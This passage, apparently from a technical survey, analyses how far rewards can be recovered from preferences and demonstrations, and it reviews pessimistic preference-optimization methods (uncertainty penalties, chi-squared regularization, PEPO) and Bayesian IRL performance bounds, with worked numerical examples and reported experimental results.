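| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | potential shaping with one shared potential for all starting states, plus rewards for unreachable steps |
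| Noisy comparisons of parts of episodes | only rewards for impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of parts of episodes | at least the overall scale and rewards for impossible steps, and sometimes much more |

DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model of noisy comparisons, in which people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. Under this model, noisy comparisons contain more information than noiseless ones, because the error rate shows the size of the gap. A perfectly reliable judge would rank three outcomes the same way whether they were worth 0, 1 and 1.5 or 0, 1 and 3, so the ranking alone doesn't determine whether getting the middle outcome for sure is better than an even gamble between the best and the worst. Noisy comparisons have this advantage only if the noise has exactly the assumed form, since with some other kinds of noise the error rate wouldn't show the size of the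 gap.

The row on whole episodes suggests a way to reduce the ambiguity for language models. If people also compared responses to different prompts, the separate constant for each prompt would become one constant shared by all of them. DPO only compares responses to the same prompt, so it can't do this. Comparisons across prompts might be hard to make, since it isn't obvious whether a good poem is better than a correct proof.

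Despite this ambiguity, nearly all of these kinds of data are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, though noiseless comparisons are an exception. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes, or when someone wants to read the reward as a description of what the agent values.

### State-only shifts and anchor actions

The squared penalty in IQ-Learn's objective selects one member of the feasible set, and Kang shows that the two main terms do not affect this choice. The first term is the average recovered reward on the expert's steps, and the second is −(1 − γ) times the soft value of the starting states. A state-only shift adds c(s) to every Q-value in state s, which changes each recovered reward by c(s) − γE[c(s′)]. This is potential shaping with the opposite sign. Along the expert's path these changes cancel except at the start, so the first term rises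 by (1 − γ) · c(s₀). The second term falls by the same amount, so their sum does not change.

For the cleaning robot, which starts charged, suppose we add 10 to both Q-values in the charged state. The first main term rises by 1 and the second falls by 1. All three rewards in this table produce the same policy:

| State and action | True reward | After adding 10 when charged | Smallest average square |
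|---|---|---|---|
| Charged, clean | 1 | 11 | 0.18 |
| Charged, recharge | 0 | 1 | −0.34 |
| Flat, clean | 0 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Flat, recharge | 0 | −9 | 0.20 |

The last column is the feasible reward with the smallest average square on the robot's own steps, which is the one the penalty favours. This reward is slightly higher for recharging a flat battery than for cleaning, although the true reward is for cleaning alone. IQ-Learn's output would differ somewhat because it balances the penalty against accurate imitation. Still, the penalty favours small rewards whether or not they are the true ones, and Kang concludes that IQ-Learn does not identify a unique reward.

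Economists solve this problem with an anchor action, an action in each state whose reward they already know or set by convention. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, since its cost is part of the model's specification. Kang gives a three-step proof that anchors remove all the remaining freedom if the environment's dynamics, γ and β are known:

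1. The log ratios give the differences between the Q-values in each state.
2. If the anchor a₀ has a reward of 0, the feasible-reward formula becomes V(s) = γ · E[V(s′)] − β · log(π(a₀|s)/π_ref(a₀|s)), with s′ the state after the anchor. This has exactly one solution for V.
3. Putting V back into the formula gives the reward of every other action.

Suppose we know that recharging earns the robot 0. In the charged state, the log ratio for recharging is −0.307 and recharging leads back to the same state, so V = 0.9V + 0.307, which gives V = 3.07. In the flat state, V = 0.9 × 3.07 − 0.20 = 2.56. The reward for cleaning while charged is then 0.23 + 3.07 − 0.9 × 2.56, which is 1 up to rounding.

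The anchor's reward has to come from a source other than the behaviour, and an error in it affects all the other recovered rewards. If the true reward for recharging were -0.5 instead of 0, this method would overstate every reward by 0.5. For a language model, a developer could set the reward of a standard refusal to 0 for every prompt and score other responses by how far their log ratios exceed the refusal's. But refusing a dangerous request is much better than refusing a harmless one, so the scores would not be comparable across prompts.

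Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a relative of GAIL, can instead assume that the reward depends only on the state. Kang shows that this recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, training reaches an exact optimum and the states are sufficiently connected. The last condition requires a chain between any two states in which each neighbouring pair shares a possible predecessor. Token-by-token text generation is a deterministic environment but fails this condition. Each partial text has only one possible predecessor, so the states split into separate groups, each with its own predecessor.

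### Separating rationality from reward

All these results assume that we know how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split an agent into a reward and a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. They show that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is trivial, because a planner can output that policy for every reward.

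Watching the agent in more environments resolved the two-action example, but it doesn't necessarily help here. A robot that earns 1 for cleaning and seeks the highest total reward behaves identically in every environment to one that earns −1 for cleaning and seeks the lowest, because both clean as much as they can. This ambiguity can matter a lot. Armstrong and Mindermann point to an earlier theorem which implies that any policy a helper follows without knowing the reward will, under some reward, fall short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

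A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. They describe three pairs that are easy to build from the policy itself:

- a planner that always outputs the policy, with a reward of zero
- a planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does
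- a planner that minimizes immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what the policy does

These planner-reward pairs each need little more than a description of the policy, so they are among the simplest that fit the behaviour in any reasonable programming language. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also adds very little to the description's length, so a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

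The weakest part of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that a sensible explanation is much more complex than the simplest one. They argue that a sensible explanation must specify human biases in great detail, for example why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But these effects appear in behaviour, so any full description of the policy must include them too. If a mind consists of a goal and a separate planning process, the shortest description of its behaviour might have the same structure. This objection does not undermine the sign-reversal argument, although a strict preference for shorter programs might still rule out the reversed pair for being a few bits longer.

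They conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't come from observation alone. They note that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, often in similar ways, so people must share such assumptions. Soft optimality is also a normative assumption, since it specifies the planner completely.

Knowing how an agent is biased can make its reward much easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism in 20 random environments, each with ten states and 64 candidate rewards. When the observer knew the agent's bias, almost every type of bias had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than from a perfectly rational agent. For example, a rational driver might merge in the same way whether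 or not they like going fast, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake. But an observer who treated a biased agent as merely noisy could do worse than one who kept their original guess about the reward. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength could still do better than one who assumed noise.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour relates to reward from tasks where the rewards are known. This should be easier with AI models than with people, because a developer can train many similar models on chosen rewards, as Beigi and colleagues did with five reward models. The method still assumes that the behaviour of the model under investigation relates to its reward in the same way as it does in the training examples, and goal misgeneralization gives some reason to doubt this.

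### What a lower bound can cover

The simplest way to apply pessimism to a feasible set is to give each response the lowest reward it has under any member of the set. Without a normalization, that reward is minus infinity for every response, so the rule can't rank them. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the feasible rewards at β = 1 are −0.92, 0 and 0.92 plus any constant shared by all three, and that constant can be arbitrarily negative.

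Differences in reward between responses to the same prompt are bounded, however. The gap between C and A is 1.83 in every feasible reward at β = 1. If we know only that β is between 0.5 and 1, the gap is between 0.92 and 1.83, so 0.92 is a valid lower bound. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, also work with differences, between the returns of two trajectories or two policies. They choose the estimate with the smallest worst-case error over the feasible set, which here would be the midpoint, 1.37, with an error of at most 0.46. They call this worst-case error the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task.

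Lazzati and Metelli also restrict every reward to between 0 and 1, which gives each reward a lower limit. But taking the minimum for each step separately discards most of the information in the behaviour. In the two-action example, under this restriction, action 2 could earn 0 if leaving C earns 1, and leaving C could earn 0 if action 2 earns 1. The separate minimums add up to 0 for action 2, the same as for action 1, even though the total after action 2 is exactly 1 higher in every feasible reward. The bound therefore has to apply to differences between whole paths.

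This guarantee also depends on the environment staying the same. After the destinations swap, action 2 could be anywhere from 1 better to 1 worse than action 1 under the feasible rewards between 0 and 1, because the agent may have chosen action 2 for its own reward or for the reward on leaving C.

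## Applying pessimism to log-ratio rewards

If we know β and the reference policy, the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt are well defined, which is enough to apply a penalty. We can subtract a measure of uncertainty from each response's log-ratio reward, optimize a policy against the result, and compare the new policy's behaviour with the original's. For one-step decisions, a short formula gives the optimized policy without any training.

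### A penalty reweights the old policy

Let π be the trained policy and u(x,y) the penalty for response y to prompt x. The penalized reward is

β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − u(x,y)

The soft-optimal policy for this reward, with the same reference policy and the same β, is proportional to π_ref(y|x) times the exponential of the reward divided by β. The exponential of the log ratio is π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so the reference probabilities cancel:

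π_new(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp(−u(x,y)/β)

If u is zero for every response, extracting the reward and optimizing it again gives back the old policy, so any change in behaviour comes from u.

π_ref also cancels in the objective. The average penalized reward minus β times the divergence from π_ref equals minus the average penalty, minus β times the divergence from π. Optimizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as starting from the trained policy and penalizing it for uncertainty. Anyone who has π and u can do this without extracting the reward or having π_ref.

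In the three-response example, the trained policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose we trust the rewards of A and B but not that of C, and set u to 0, 0 and 1 with β = 1. C's weight falls to 0.5 × 0.37, or 0.18. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.29, 0.44 and 0.27, so C goes from the most likely response to the least likely. We can't tell from this calculation whether C is really worse than it looks, so u must already contain that information.

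Adding the same amount to all three penalties changes nothing, because the rescaling removes it. This matters for some methods that look pessimistic. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, add a learned score for each prompt, called an anchor, to preference training. Preferred responses should score above the anchor and rejected ones below it. They interpret the anchor as an uncertainty penalty û(x) and write the resulting policy as proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) − û(x))/β), which they compare to a lower confidence bound. But û depends only on the prompt, so it multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor and cancels. The anchor therefore can't make the soft-optimal policy more cautious about one response than another, though it may still help with training, for instance because it lets the method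 learn from responses that don't come in pairs.

### Changing the temperature

The old policy comes back only if β is the same in both steps. If we extract the reward at β and optimize it at a different temperature β′, the result is

π_new(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 − β/β′) · π(y|x)^(β/β′) · exp(−u(x,y)/β′)

The table shows this for the same example, with β = 1 and the same penalty of 1 on C.

| Response | Trained policy | β′ = 1, penalty | β′ = 0.5, no penalty | β′ = 0.5, penalty | β′ = 2, no penalty | β′ = 2, penalty |
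|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Halving the temperature sharpens the old policy's preferences, which is how Watson and colleagues improved a cloned policy, while doubling it moves the policy back towards the reference. An experiment that both changes the temperature and adds a penalty mixes two effects, so the right baseline is the policy optimized at β′ without a penalty.

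Someone who doesn't know the true β can still recover the old policy by using any guess in both steps, but the guess changes the strength of the penalty. With a guess of 2, the penalized probabilities in this example are 0.25, 0.37 and 0.38, so C is still the most likely response. With a guess of 0.1, a common setting for DPO, a penalty of 1 divides C's weight by about 22,000.

### Actions with later consequences

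The formula fails when an action changes which states come next, because a penalty on a later action also counts against the actions that lead to it. In the cleaning robot example, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, suppose we give recharging a flat battery a penalty of 1 because we have little evidence about it.

The trained policy recharges a flat battery 61% of the time. The one-step formula lowers this to 37% and doesn't change the policy in the charged state, where the robot cleans 63% of the time. If we solve the soft Bellman equation with the penalized reward, the robot cleans 52% of the time in both states. Cleaning with a charged battery becomes less attractive because it leads towards the penalty. Leaving the battery flat only postpones the penalty and earns nothing in the meantime, so the robot recharges more often than under the one-step formula.

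A penalty of zero still returns the old policy. The correct multi-step rule multiplies π(a|s) by exp(−U(s,a)/β), where U is the action's own penalty plus the discounted sum of later penalties, including those for departing from π. Calculating U requires a model of the environment or more training in that environment.

### Putting the penalty into the DPO loss

A language model has far too many possible responses for us to reweight them one by one, so some researchers build the penalty into training. If a policy is soft-optimal for r − u, its log ratio equals r − u up to a constant for each prompt. The reward r is then the log ratio plus u, and inserting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives

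minimize over π: −E[log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) + u(x,y_w) − u(x,y_l))]

where r̂ is the log-ratio reward, y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Xiong and colleagues derived this loss as a way to apply a lower confidence bound without a separate reinforcement learning step. With unlimited data and a fully flexible policy, its solution is the ordinary DPO policy times exp(−u/β), rescaled, as the formula above implies.

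Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the same loss and tested it against alternatives. DPO makes its largest updates on pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round, and some of those pairs are mislabelled, so they wanted to weaken updates on doubtful labels. With their loss, training raises the probability of the preferred response less when that response is uncertain, and lowers the probability of the rejected response further when that one is uncertain. If both are equally uncertain, the terms cancel and the loss is the same as in plain DPO.

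Because of this cancellation, training on pairs can miss shifts that reweighting produces. In the example, if A and C each have a penalty of 1 and B has none, reweighting moves probability to B, giving 0.13, 0.54 and 0.33 for A, B and C. Training on a dataset that only compares A with C can't produce that shift, because the penalties cancel in every pair and the loss never involves B.

Houliston and colleagues tried to avoid the cancellation with a multiplicative penalty, which replaces r with r · exp(−u/τ), where τ is a constant that sets the penalty's strength. The loss then multiplies each log ratio by exp(u/τ) before the comparison. The constant β log Z(x) no longer cancels between the two responses, so Houliston and colleagues assume that Z(x) is close to 1 and drop it. The penalty also raises negative rewards, because it shrinks them towards zero. In the example, A has a log-ratio reward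 of −0.92. If exp(−u/τ) is 0.37 for A and 1 for the others, A's reward rises to −0.34 and its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.31. The subtractive penalty with u = 1 on A would lower its probability to 0.08. Negative rewards aren't rare, because the average log ratio over the reference policy's own responses is never above zero.

Houliston and colleagues used Anthropic-HH, a set of about 160,000 pairs of conversations in which people marked the more helpful or harmless one. They trained five GPT-2 reward models, each on a different 90% of the data, and measured uncertainty by how much the five disagreed, so the penalty came from these models and not from the policy. The policy was GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters and is very small by current standards. The table gives the average reward of each model's responses to 500 test prompts, with a standard error of about 0.011 for the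 trained models. The last column covers the 50 prompts where the ensemble was least certain about the two recorded responses.

| Method | Penalty strength | Reward, all prompts | Reward, 50 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before DPO | none | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| DPO | none | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Subtractive | 10% | −0.005 | −0.300 |
| Subtractive | 30% | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Subtractive | 50% | −0.015 | −0.086 |
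| Multiplicative | 10% | 0.056 | −0.069 |
| Multiplicative | 30% | 0.099 | −0.083 |
| Multiplicative | 50% | 0.097 | −0.222 |

The subtractive penalty, the standard form of pessimism, scored about the same as plain DPO over all prompts. The multiplicative penalty scored higher, but this is weak evidence of better responses because the scores come from the same five reward models that supplied the penalty, and those models matched the human labels on only about two thirds of the test pairs. For an example prompt about which herbs can cure cancer, the response that people preferred, which warned against using herbs, scored 0.65. A response from a model with the subtractive penalty listed remedies that included raisins, an antidepressant and "Lampshade", and it scored 3.13.

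Houliston and colleagues also propose using the uncertainty of the log ratio itself, which would make the reward models unnecessary, but they didn't test this. They mainly suggest measuring it by the policy's entropy, or how varied its responses to a prompt are. Entropy has one value per prompt, so as a penalty on rewards it would cancel like the anchor above. They suggest adding it directly to the loss, which can still weaken the updates on some prompts.

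### Coverage

Plain DPO has no protection against overrated responses that the data rarely include. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response beat the second. DPO reduces the second response's probability to zero, but its loss doesn't depend on how the rest is divided, as long as the first response gets some. A policy that gives half its probability to the third response, the worst of the three, therefore minimizes the loss just as well as one that always gives the best response.

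Theorists describe this problem with a coverage coefficient. For a policy π, the coefficient is the average of π(y|x)/π_data(y|x) over π's own responses, where π_data is the policy that produced the responses in the dataset. It is 1 if the two policies are identical, and it gets large if π often gives responses that π_data rarely gave. Suppose three responses make up 4%, 93% and 3% of the data. A policy that always gives the second response has a coefficient of about 1.08 (1/0.93), and one that always gives the third has a coefficient of about 33 (1/0.03).

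A method has a single-policy guarantee if the amount of data it needs to match a given policy depends only on that policy's coefficient. With DPO, the amount depends on the largest coefficient among all the policies it could output, which here is 33 even though the data cover the second response very well. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) calls the single-policy guarantee the gold standard in reinforcement learning from fixed datasets. The guarantee also means the trained policy can't be much worse than the policy that generated the data.

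The divergence penalty in DPO isn't strong enough to give this guarantee. Suppose a response has probability 0.001 under the reference policy and 0.1 under the trained policy. It adds 0.1 × log(100), or 0.46, to the KL divergence, but 0.1 × 100, or 10, to the coverage coefficient. Huang and colleagues therefore add the chi-squared divergence, which is the coverage coefficient relative to the reference policy, apart from constants. If the reference policy generated the data, this acts as pessimism, because responses with low reference probability appear rarely and their rewards are poorly known.

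The method changes one line of the DPO loss, which also changes the extraction formula. With equal weights on the two divergences, the reward implied by a policy is β times the sum of the log ratio and the ratio itself, up to a constant. In the example, C's probability is 2.5 times its reference probability and A's is 0.4 times. At β = 1, the log ratios differ by 1.83 and the ratios by 2.1, so the policy implies a reward gap of 3.93 instead of 1.83. The same preferences therefore move the policy less than they would under standard DPO. An auditor who applied the usual log-ratio formula to a model trained this way would underestimate how strongly its training reward separated the two responses.

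Liu and colleagues instead add an imitation term to the DPO loss, which rewards the policy for giving high probability to responses from a well-covered distribution, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. In the one-comparison case, this moves all the probability to the first response. They derive the term from a worst case in which an adversary picks the reward function, trying to fit the comparisons while keeping the policy's expected reward low. Measured relative to the average reward of the well-covered responses, the best any policy can do against a reward r is β log Z(x) minus that average. This equals minus β times the average of log(π/π_ref) over the well-covered responses, where π is the soft-optimal policy for r, so the adversary's penalty becomes ordinary imitation learning.

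*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) contains a similar regularized DPO loss, which corresponds to a worst case over all log-ratio rewards that nearly minimize the DPO loss. This helps with the runaway rewards that single labels cause, because these near-minimizing rewards include some with finite gaps, and the worst case can be one of them.

Both guarantees have conditions that are hard to meet. Huang and colleagues show that DPO with an imitation term loses its single-policy guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, meaning any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set. Neural networks don't satisfy this. Their method avoids the convexity condition but assumes the reference policy generated the data.

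### PEPO

Developers often train on responses from other models. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many language models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities aren't public. The reference policy then says little about which responses the data cover. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization) for this situation. It replaces coverage with disagreement between policies and works in four steps:

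1. Divide the comparisons into L separate parts of equal size and train one policy on each, using a slightly modified DPO loss.
2. Compute each policy's log ratio, and centre it by subtracting the policy's average log ratio over responses to the same prompt in the other parts of the data.
3. Give each response the lowest of the L centred log ratios, times β, as its reward.
4. Sample from the soft-optimal policy for that reward.

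The modified loss in the first step adds a positive margin λ to the reward gap. In the theoretical version, this has the same effect as adding two losses to the winner's record in each pair of responses. If one response beat another in all four comparisons, plain DPO would push the reward gap to infinity. With the two added losses, the estimated win rate is 4/6 and the gap is 0.69.

Centring is necessary because each policy's log ratio includes its own constant for each prompt, so a low value might reflect the constant instead of a low reward. Centring works if the true rewards average to zero over the data for each prompt, which we can assume because the constant is arbitrary. But we can't centre the log ratios for a new user's prompt, because the data contain no responses to it.

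In the fourth step the reference policy cancels again. The output policy is proportional to the lowest of the L probabilities, after the centring adjustment. Suppose two policies give the three responses these probabilities, and ignore centring:

| Response | First policy | Second policy | Lower of the two | PEPO's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
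| C | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

This is the reweighting formula with a particular choice of u. Relative to the first policy, C has a penalty of β · log(0.50/0.15), or 1.20β, and the other two responses have none. The penalty comes from the second policy, since the first policy's probabilities give no reason to doubt C.

We can't sum the lowest probabilities over all of a language model's possible responses, but rejection sampling avoids the sum. We draw a response from the first policy and accept it with probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives it, divided by the first policy's probability. A and B are always accepted, while C is accepted 30% of the time. Overall, 65% of draws succeed, which equals the sum of the lowest probabilities. Sampling takes longer the more the policies disagree. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I do not know" when no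 draw succeeds within a set number of attempts.

With real models, the success rate fell towards zero as training went on. The sampler kept reaching its limit of about 16 attempts per answer, and an evaluation that should have taken about an hour took 80 hours. A milder rule uses the average probability minus η times the standard deviation. With two policies and η = 1, this equals the minimum. The guarantee requires η = √(L − 1), but Barla and colleagues found that 0.1 worked better in practice. In the example, this would raise C's probability from 0.23 to 0.32.

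Most of the experiments used a faster version, which takes the lowest probability any policy gives each token and rescales before choosing the next one. This applies the one-step formula in a multi-step setting, and it has the same flaw as in the robot example. Suppose two policies each start a response with token a or token b, with equal probability. After a, they agree completely on the rest. After b, there are two possible continuations, and one policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The rule for whole responses starts with b only one time in six, because the policies disagree about what follows b. The token-level rule starts with b half the time, because the policies agree on the first token.

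Barla and colleagues correctly prove that a token-by-token minimum of the log ratios is never higher than the minimum for the whole response, and they conclude that the guarantee carries over. But in the proof they treat the rescaled token-level policy as optimal for that lower reward, which it isn't in this example. The optimal policy for the token-by-token minimum also starts with b one time in six.

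### The guarantee and its limits

For the version with whole responses, Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO's output falls short of any chosen policy by at most an amount proportional to

√(C · e^R · |X| · |A|² / N)

apart from logarithmic factors and terms that depend only on R. C is the chosen policy's coverage coefficient, R is the largest possible reward, |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses, and N is the number of comparisons. Only one policy's coverage appears, and the method doesn't need to know π_data.

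In the same setting, the amount of data PEPO needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to C. The chi-squared method's requirement grows with the square of C when C isn't known in advance, and that of DPO with imitation grows with the fourth power of C. However, PEPO's requirement also grows with the square of the number of responses, while the other two grow only in proportion to that number.

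The theorem covers the tabular case, where there is a finite set of prompts and responses and the policy can set each probability separately. Language models are far from this case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so the bound is meaningless for any real dataset. The proof also needs enough policies that the lowest reward estimate is below the true reward for every prompt-response pair. The chance that this fails for a given pair is at most exp(−2L/7). For 100-token responses, the theorem requires more than 7,500 policies, while the experiments used between two and four.

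With more policies in the ensemble, each one learns from less data. Barla and colleagues tested this tradeoff on a small problem with 20 responses and no prompt. PEPO found the best response with every ensemble size they tried, but it learned fastest with three policies. The theorem would require 32 at an error rate of 5%. The theory therefore explains why an ensemble can help but is of little use for choosing its size.

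Another small experiment tested the methods with a reference policy that misrepresents the data. The three responses again made up 4%, 93% and 3% of the data, and the second was the best. When the reference policy had the same probabilities, both PEPO and the chi-squared method beat DPO. Barla and colleagues then changed the reference policy to give the third response a probability of 0.9995 and the other two 0.00025 each. Under this reference, a policy that always gives the best response has a coverage coefficient of 4,000, although the data cover it almost perfectly. The chi-squared method treated the best response's high reward as unreliable and settled on a worse response. DPO also failed, because it overrated the responses that were rare in the data. PEPO still found the best response, because the policies trained on separate parts of the data agreed on it.

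### Results with language models

Barla and colleagues trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. They used Llama-3-70B to compare each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training, on the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. PEPO's win rate rose and then held steady when it used at least three policies for Llama, or two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Stopping DPO when its loss on held-out comparisons was lowest didn't solve the problem, because its win rate was highest at a different point in training.

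The table compares the token-level version of PEPO with the two other pessimistic methods, each at its best epoch. The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points.

| Model | PEPO | Chi-squared | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's lead is larger than the sampling noise in the benchmark, but each result comes from a single training run. Choosing the best epoch by win rate also uses information that a developer wouldn't have during training. The comparison with imitation may be unfair because Barla and colleagues included rejected responses among the examples to imitate, which partly works against the preference loss. Liu and colleagues suggest imitating the preferred responses or the initial model's responses.

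The ensemble is quick to train because the policies share one frozen base model, differ only in small sets of added weights, and can train in parallel on their smaller datasets. With four policies, a pass through the data for the Llama model took 0.9 hours instead of 3.6. Generating responses takes more compute, because every response requires running all the policies. PEPO also doesn't produce a single network, so developers can't easily train the result further.

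### What the minimum is a bound on

A policy's own log ratio is exact, so when one policy gives C a probability of 0.50 and another gives it 0.15, neither number is wrong. The gap is evidence of error only if we treat both log ratios as estimates of some other quantity. Barla and colleagues treat them as estimates of the reward that they assume produced the recorded preferences through the Bradley–Terry model.

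Training the policies on separate parts of the data makes their reward estimates independent, so disagreement between them reflects sampling error, or how much the result depends on which comparisons a policy happened to see. A lower bound based on this disagreement protects against rewards that look high because of a few lucky comparisons, which is a problem when most prompts have a single label.

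Taking the minimum doesn't correct errors that all the policies share. Coste and colleagues make the same point about explicit reward models, where taking the lowest score prevents over-optimization only if at least one model doesn't overestimate the true reward. PEPO's policies have the same base model, reference policy, loss and judge. In UltraFeedback the judge is GPT-4, so if GPT-4 overrates confident answers, every part of the data contains that preference and every policy learns it. If both policies in the example gave C a probability of 0.50, the minimum would be 0.50 whether C was the best answer or only looked best to the judge.

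Collecting more comparisons of the same kind makes this worse in one respect, because the policies agree more closely and the penalty shrinks. In the example from Gopalan and colleagues, a policy with one parameter ranks the best response last even with unlimited, noise-free data. Policies trained on separate parts of such data would all converge on the same wrong ranking, so the penalty u would be zero for every response and PEPO would return the DPO policy unchanged.

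## Worst-case bounds over rewards inferred from demonstrations

PEPO and the related methods start from a particular reward, or the lowest of a few, and make it more pessimistic. Another family of methods estimates how badly a policy could do under any reward that fits the observed behaviour. Researchers developed these methods for robots that learn from people, where a handful of demonstrations leaves many rewards possible.

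### Bounding a policy's loss

Suppose a hospital robot has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to ask how far the robot's policy might fall short of the best policy for the demonstrator's unknown reward. For a candidate reward R, the loss of a policy π is

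loss(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R)

V*(R) is the highest expected return that any policy can get under R, and V^π(R) is the return of π.

Doubling a reward doubles the loss, so the worst case over all rewards is infinite unless we fix the scale. Brown and Niekum write the reward as a weighted sum of state features and make the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. If the demonstrator is optimal, the worst-case loss is then the largest difference between how often any feature occurs in the demonstrations and how often it occurs under the policy, because an adversary would put all the weight on that feature. But the demonstrator's actions may make a reward that depends only on that feature very unlikely.

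Brown and Niekum therefore use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which weighs rewards by how well they explain the demonstrations. It assumes that the demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(c · Q*(s,a)), where Q*(s,a) is the return from taking a and then acting optimally. The constant c plays the role of 1/β, so a large c means few mistakes. The procedure has three steps:

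1. Sample many rewards from the posterior distribution. The sampler repeatedly makes a small change to the weights, solves for the optimal policy again, and is more likely to keep a change that makes the demonstrations more probable.
2. Compute the policy's loss under each sampled reward and sort the losses.
3. Report a loss near the top of the list.

The α-worst-case loss is the level that the loss stays at or below with probability α. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the simplest estimate is the 950th smallest loss. Brown and Niekum allow for sampling error by using a larger loss from the sample, and for 95% confidence their formula gives the 961st smallest.

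α accounts for uncertainty about which reward is right, while the 95% confidence covers only the error from drawing a limited number of samples. The formula treats those samples as independent, although successive samples from this kind of sampler are usually similar. Neither percentage covers a wrong value of c, missing features or a misleading prior. If c, the features and the prior are all right, a user can conclude that the policy has at most about a 5% chance of losing more than the reported amount.

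### Grid and driving experiments

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of terrain. The learner didn't know the reward for each type, and each move had a 30% chance of sending the learner sideways. The table shows the average amount by which the bounds exceeded the true loss, for policies from an older imitation algorithm. The last row is for a theoretical bound from 2008.

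| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Grids where the bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case at α = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Worst case at α = 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Older theoretical bound | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The older bound is uninformative here because it is no lower than the maximum possible loss. Rewards for any two cells differ by at most 1, and γ is 0.9, so no policy can lose more than 10. The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the new bound with one demonstration at α = 0.95.

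The bounds depend heavily on c. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave bounds that nearly always held and were tighter than the feature-count bound. With c = 50, the method treated the random actions as deliberate, and the bound often fell below the true loss.

In the driving experiment, the learner saw one demonstration of 100 steps, in which a car changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. Brown and Niekum then ranked three policies by their loss bounds, averaged over 20 runs:

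| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Bayesian bound, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the safe driver last because its lane use differs most from the demonstration, and an adversary can suppose that the demonstrator cared only about lanes. The Bayesian bound ranks the drivers correctly because the demonstrator steered around cars, which a demonstrator who cared only about lanes would have had no reason to do.

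Brown and Niekum also used the bound to improve a policy. In a small grid, one demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones, but not how much worse. Under the most likely reward, red was only slightly worse, so the policy for that reward would cross red cells. They then changed the policy one state at a time, making only changes that lowered its worst-case loss at α = 0.99, and the resulting policy avoided red cells.

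### Worst case or average

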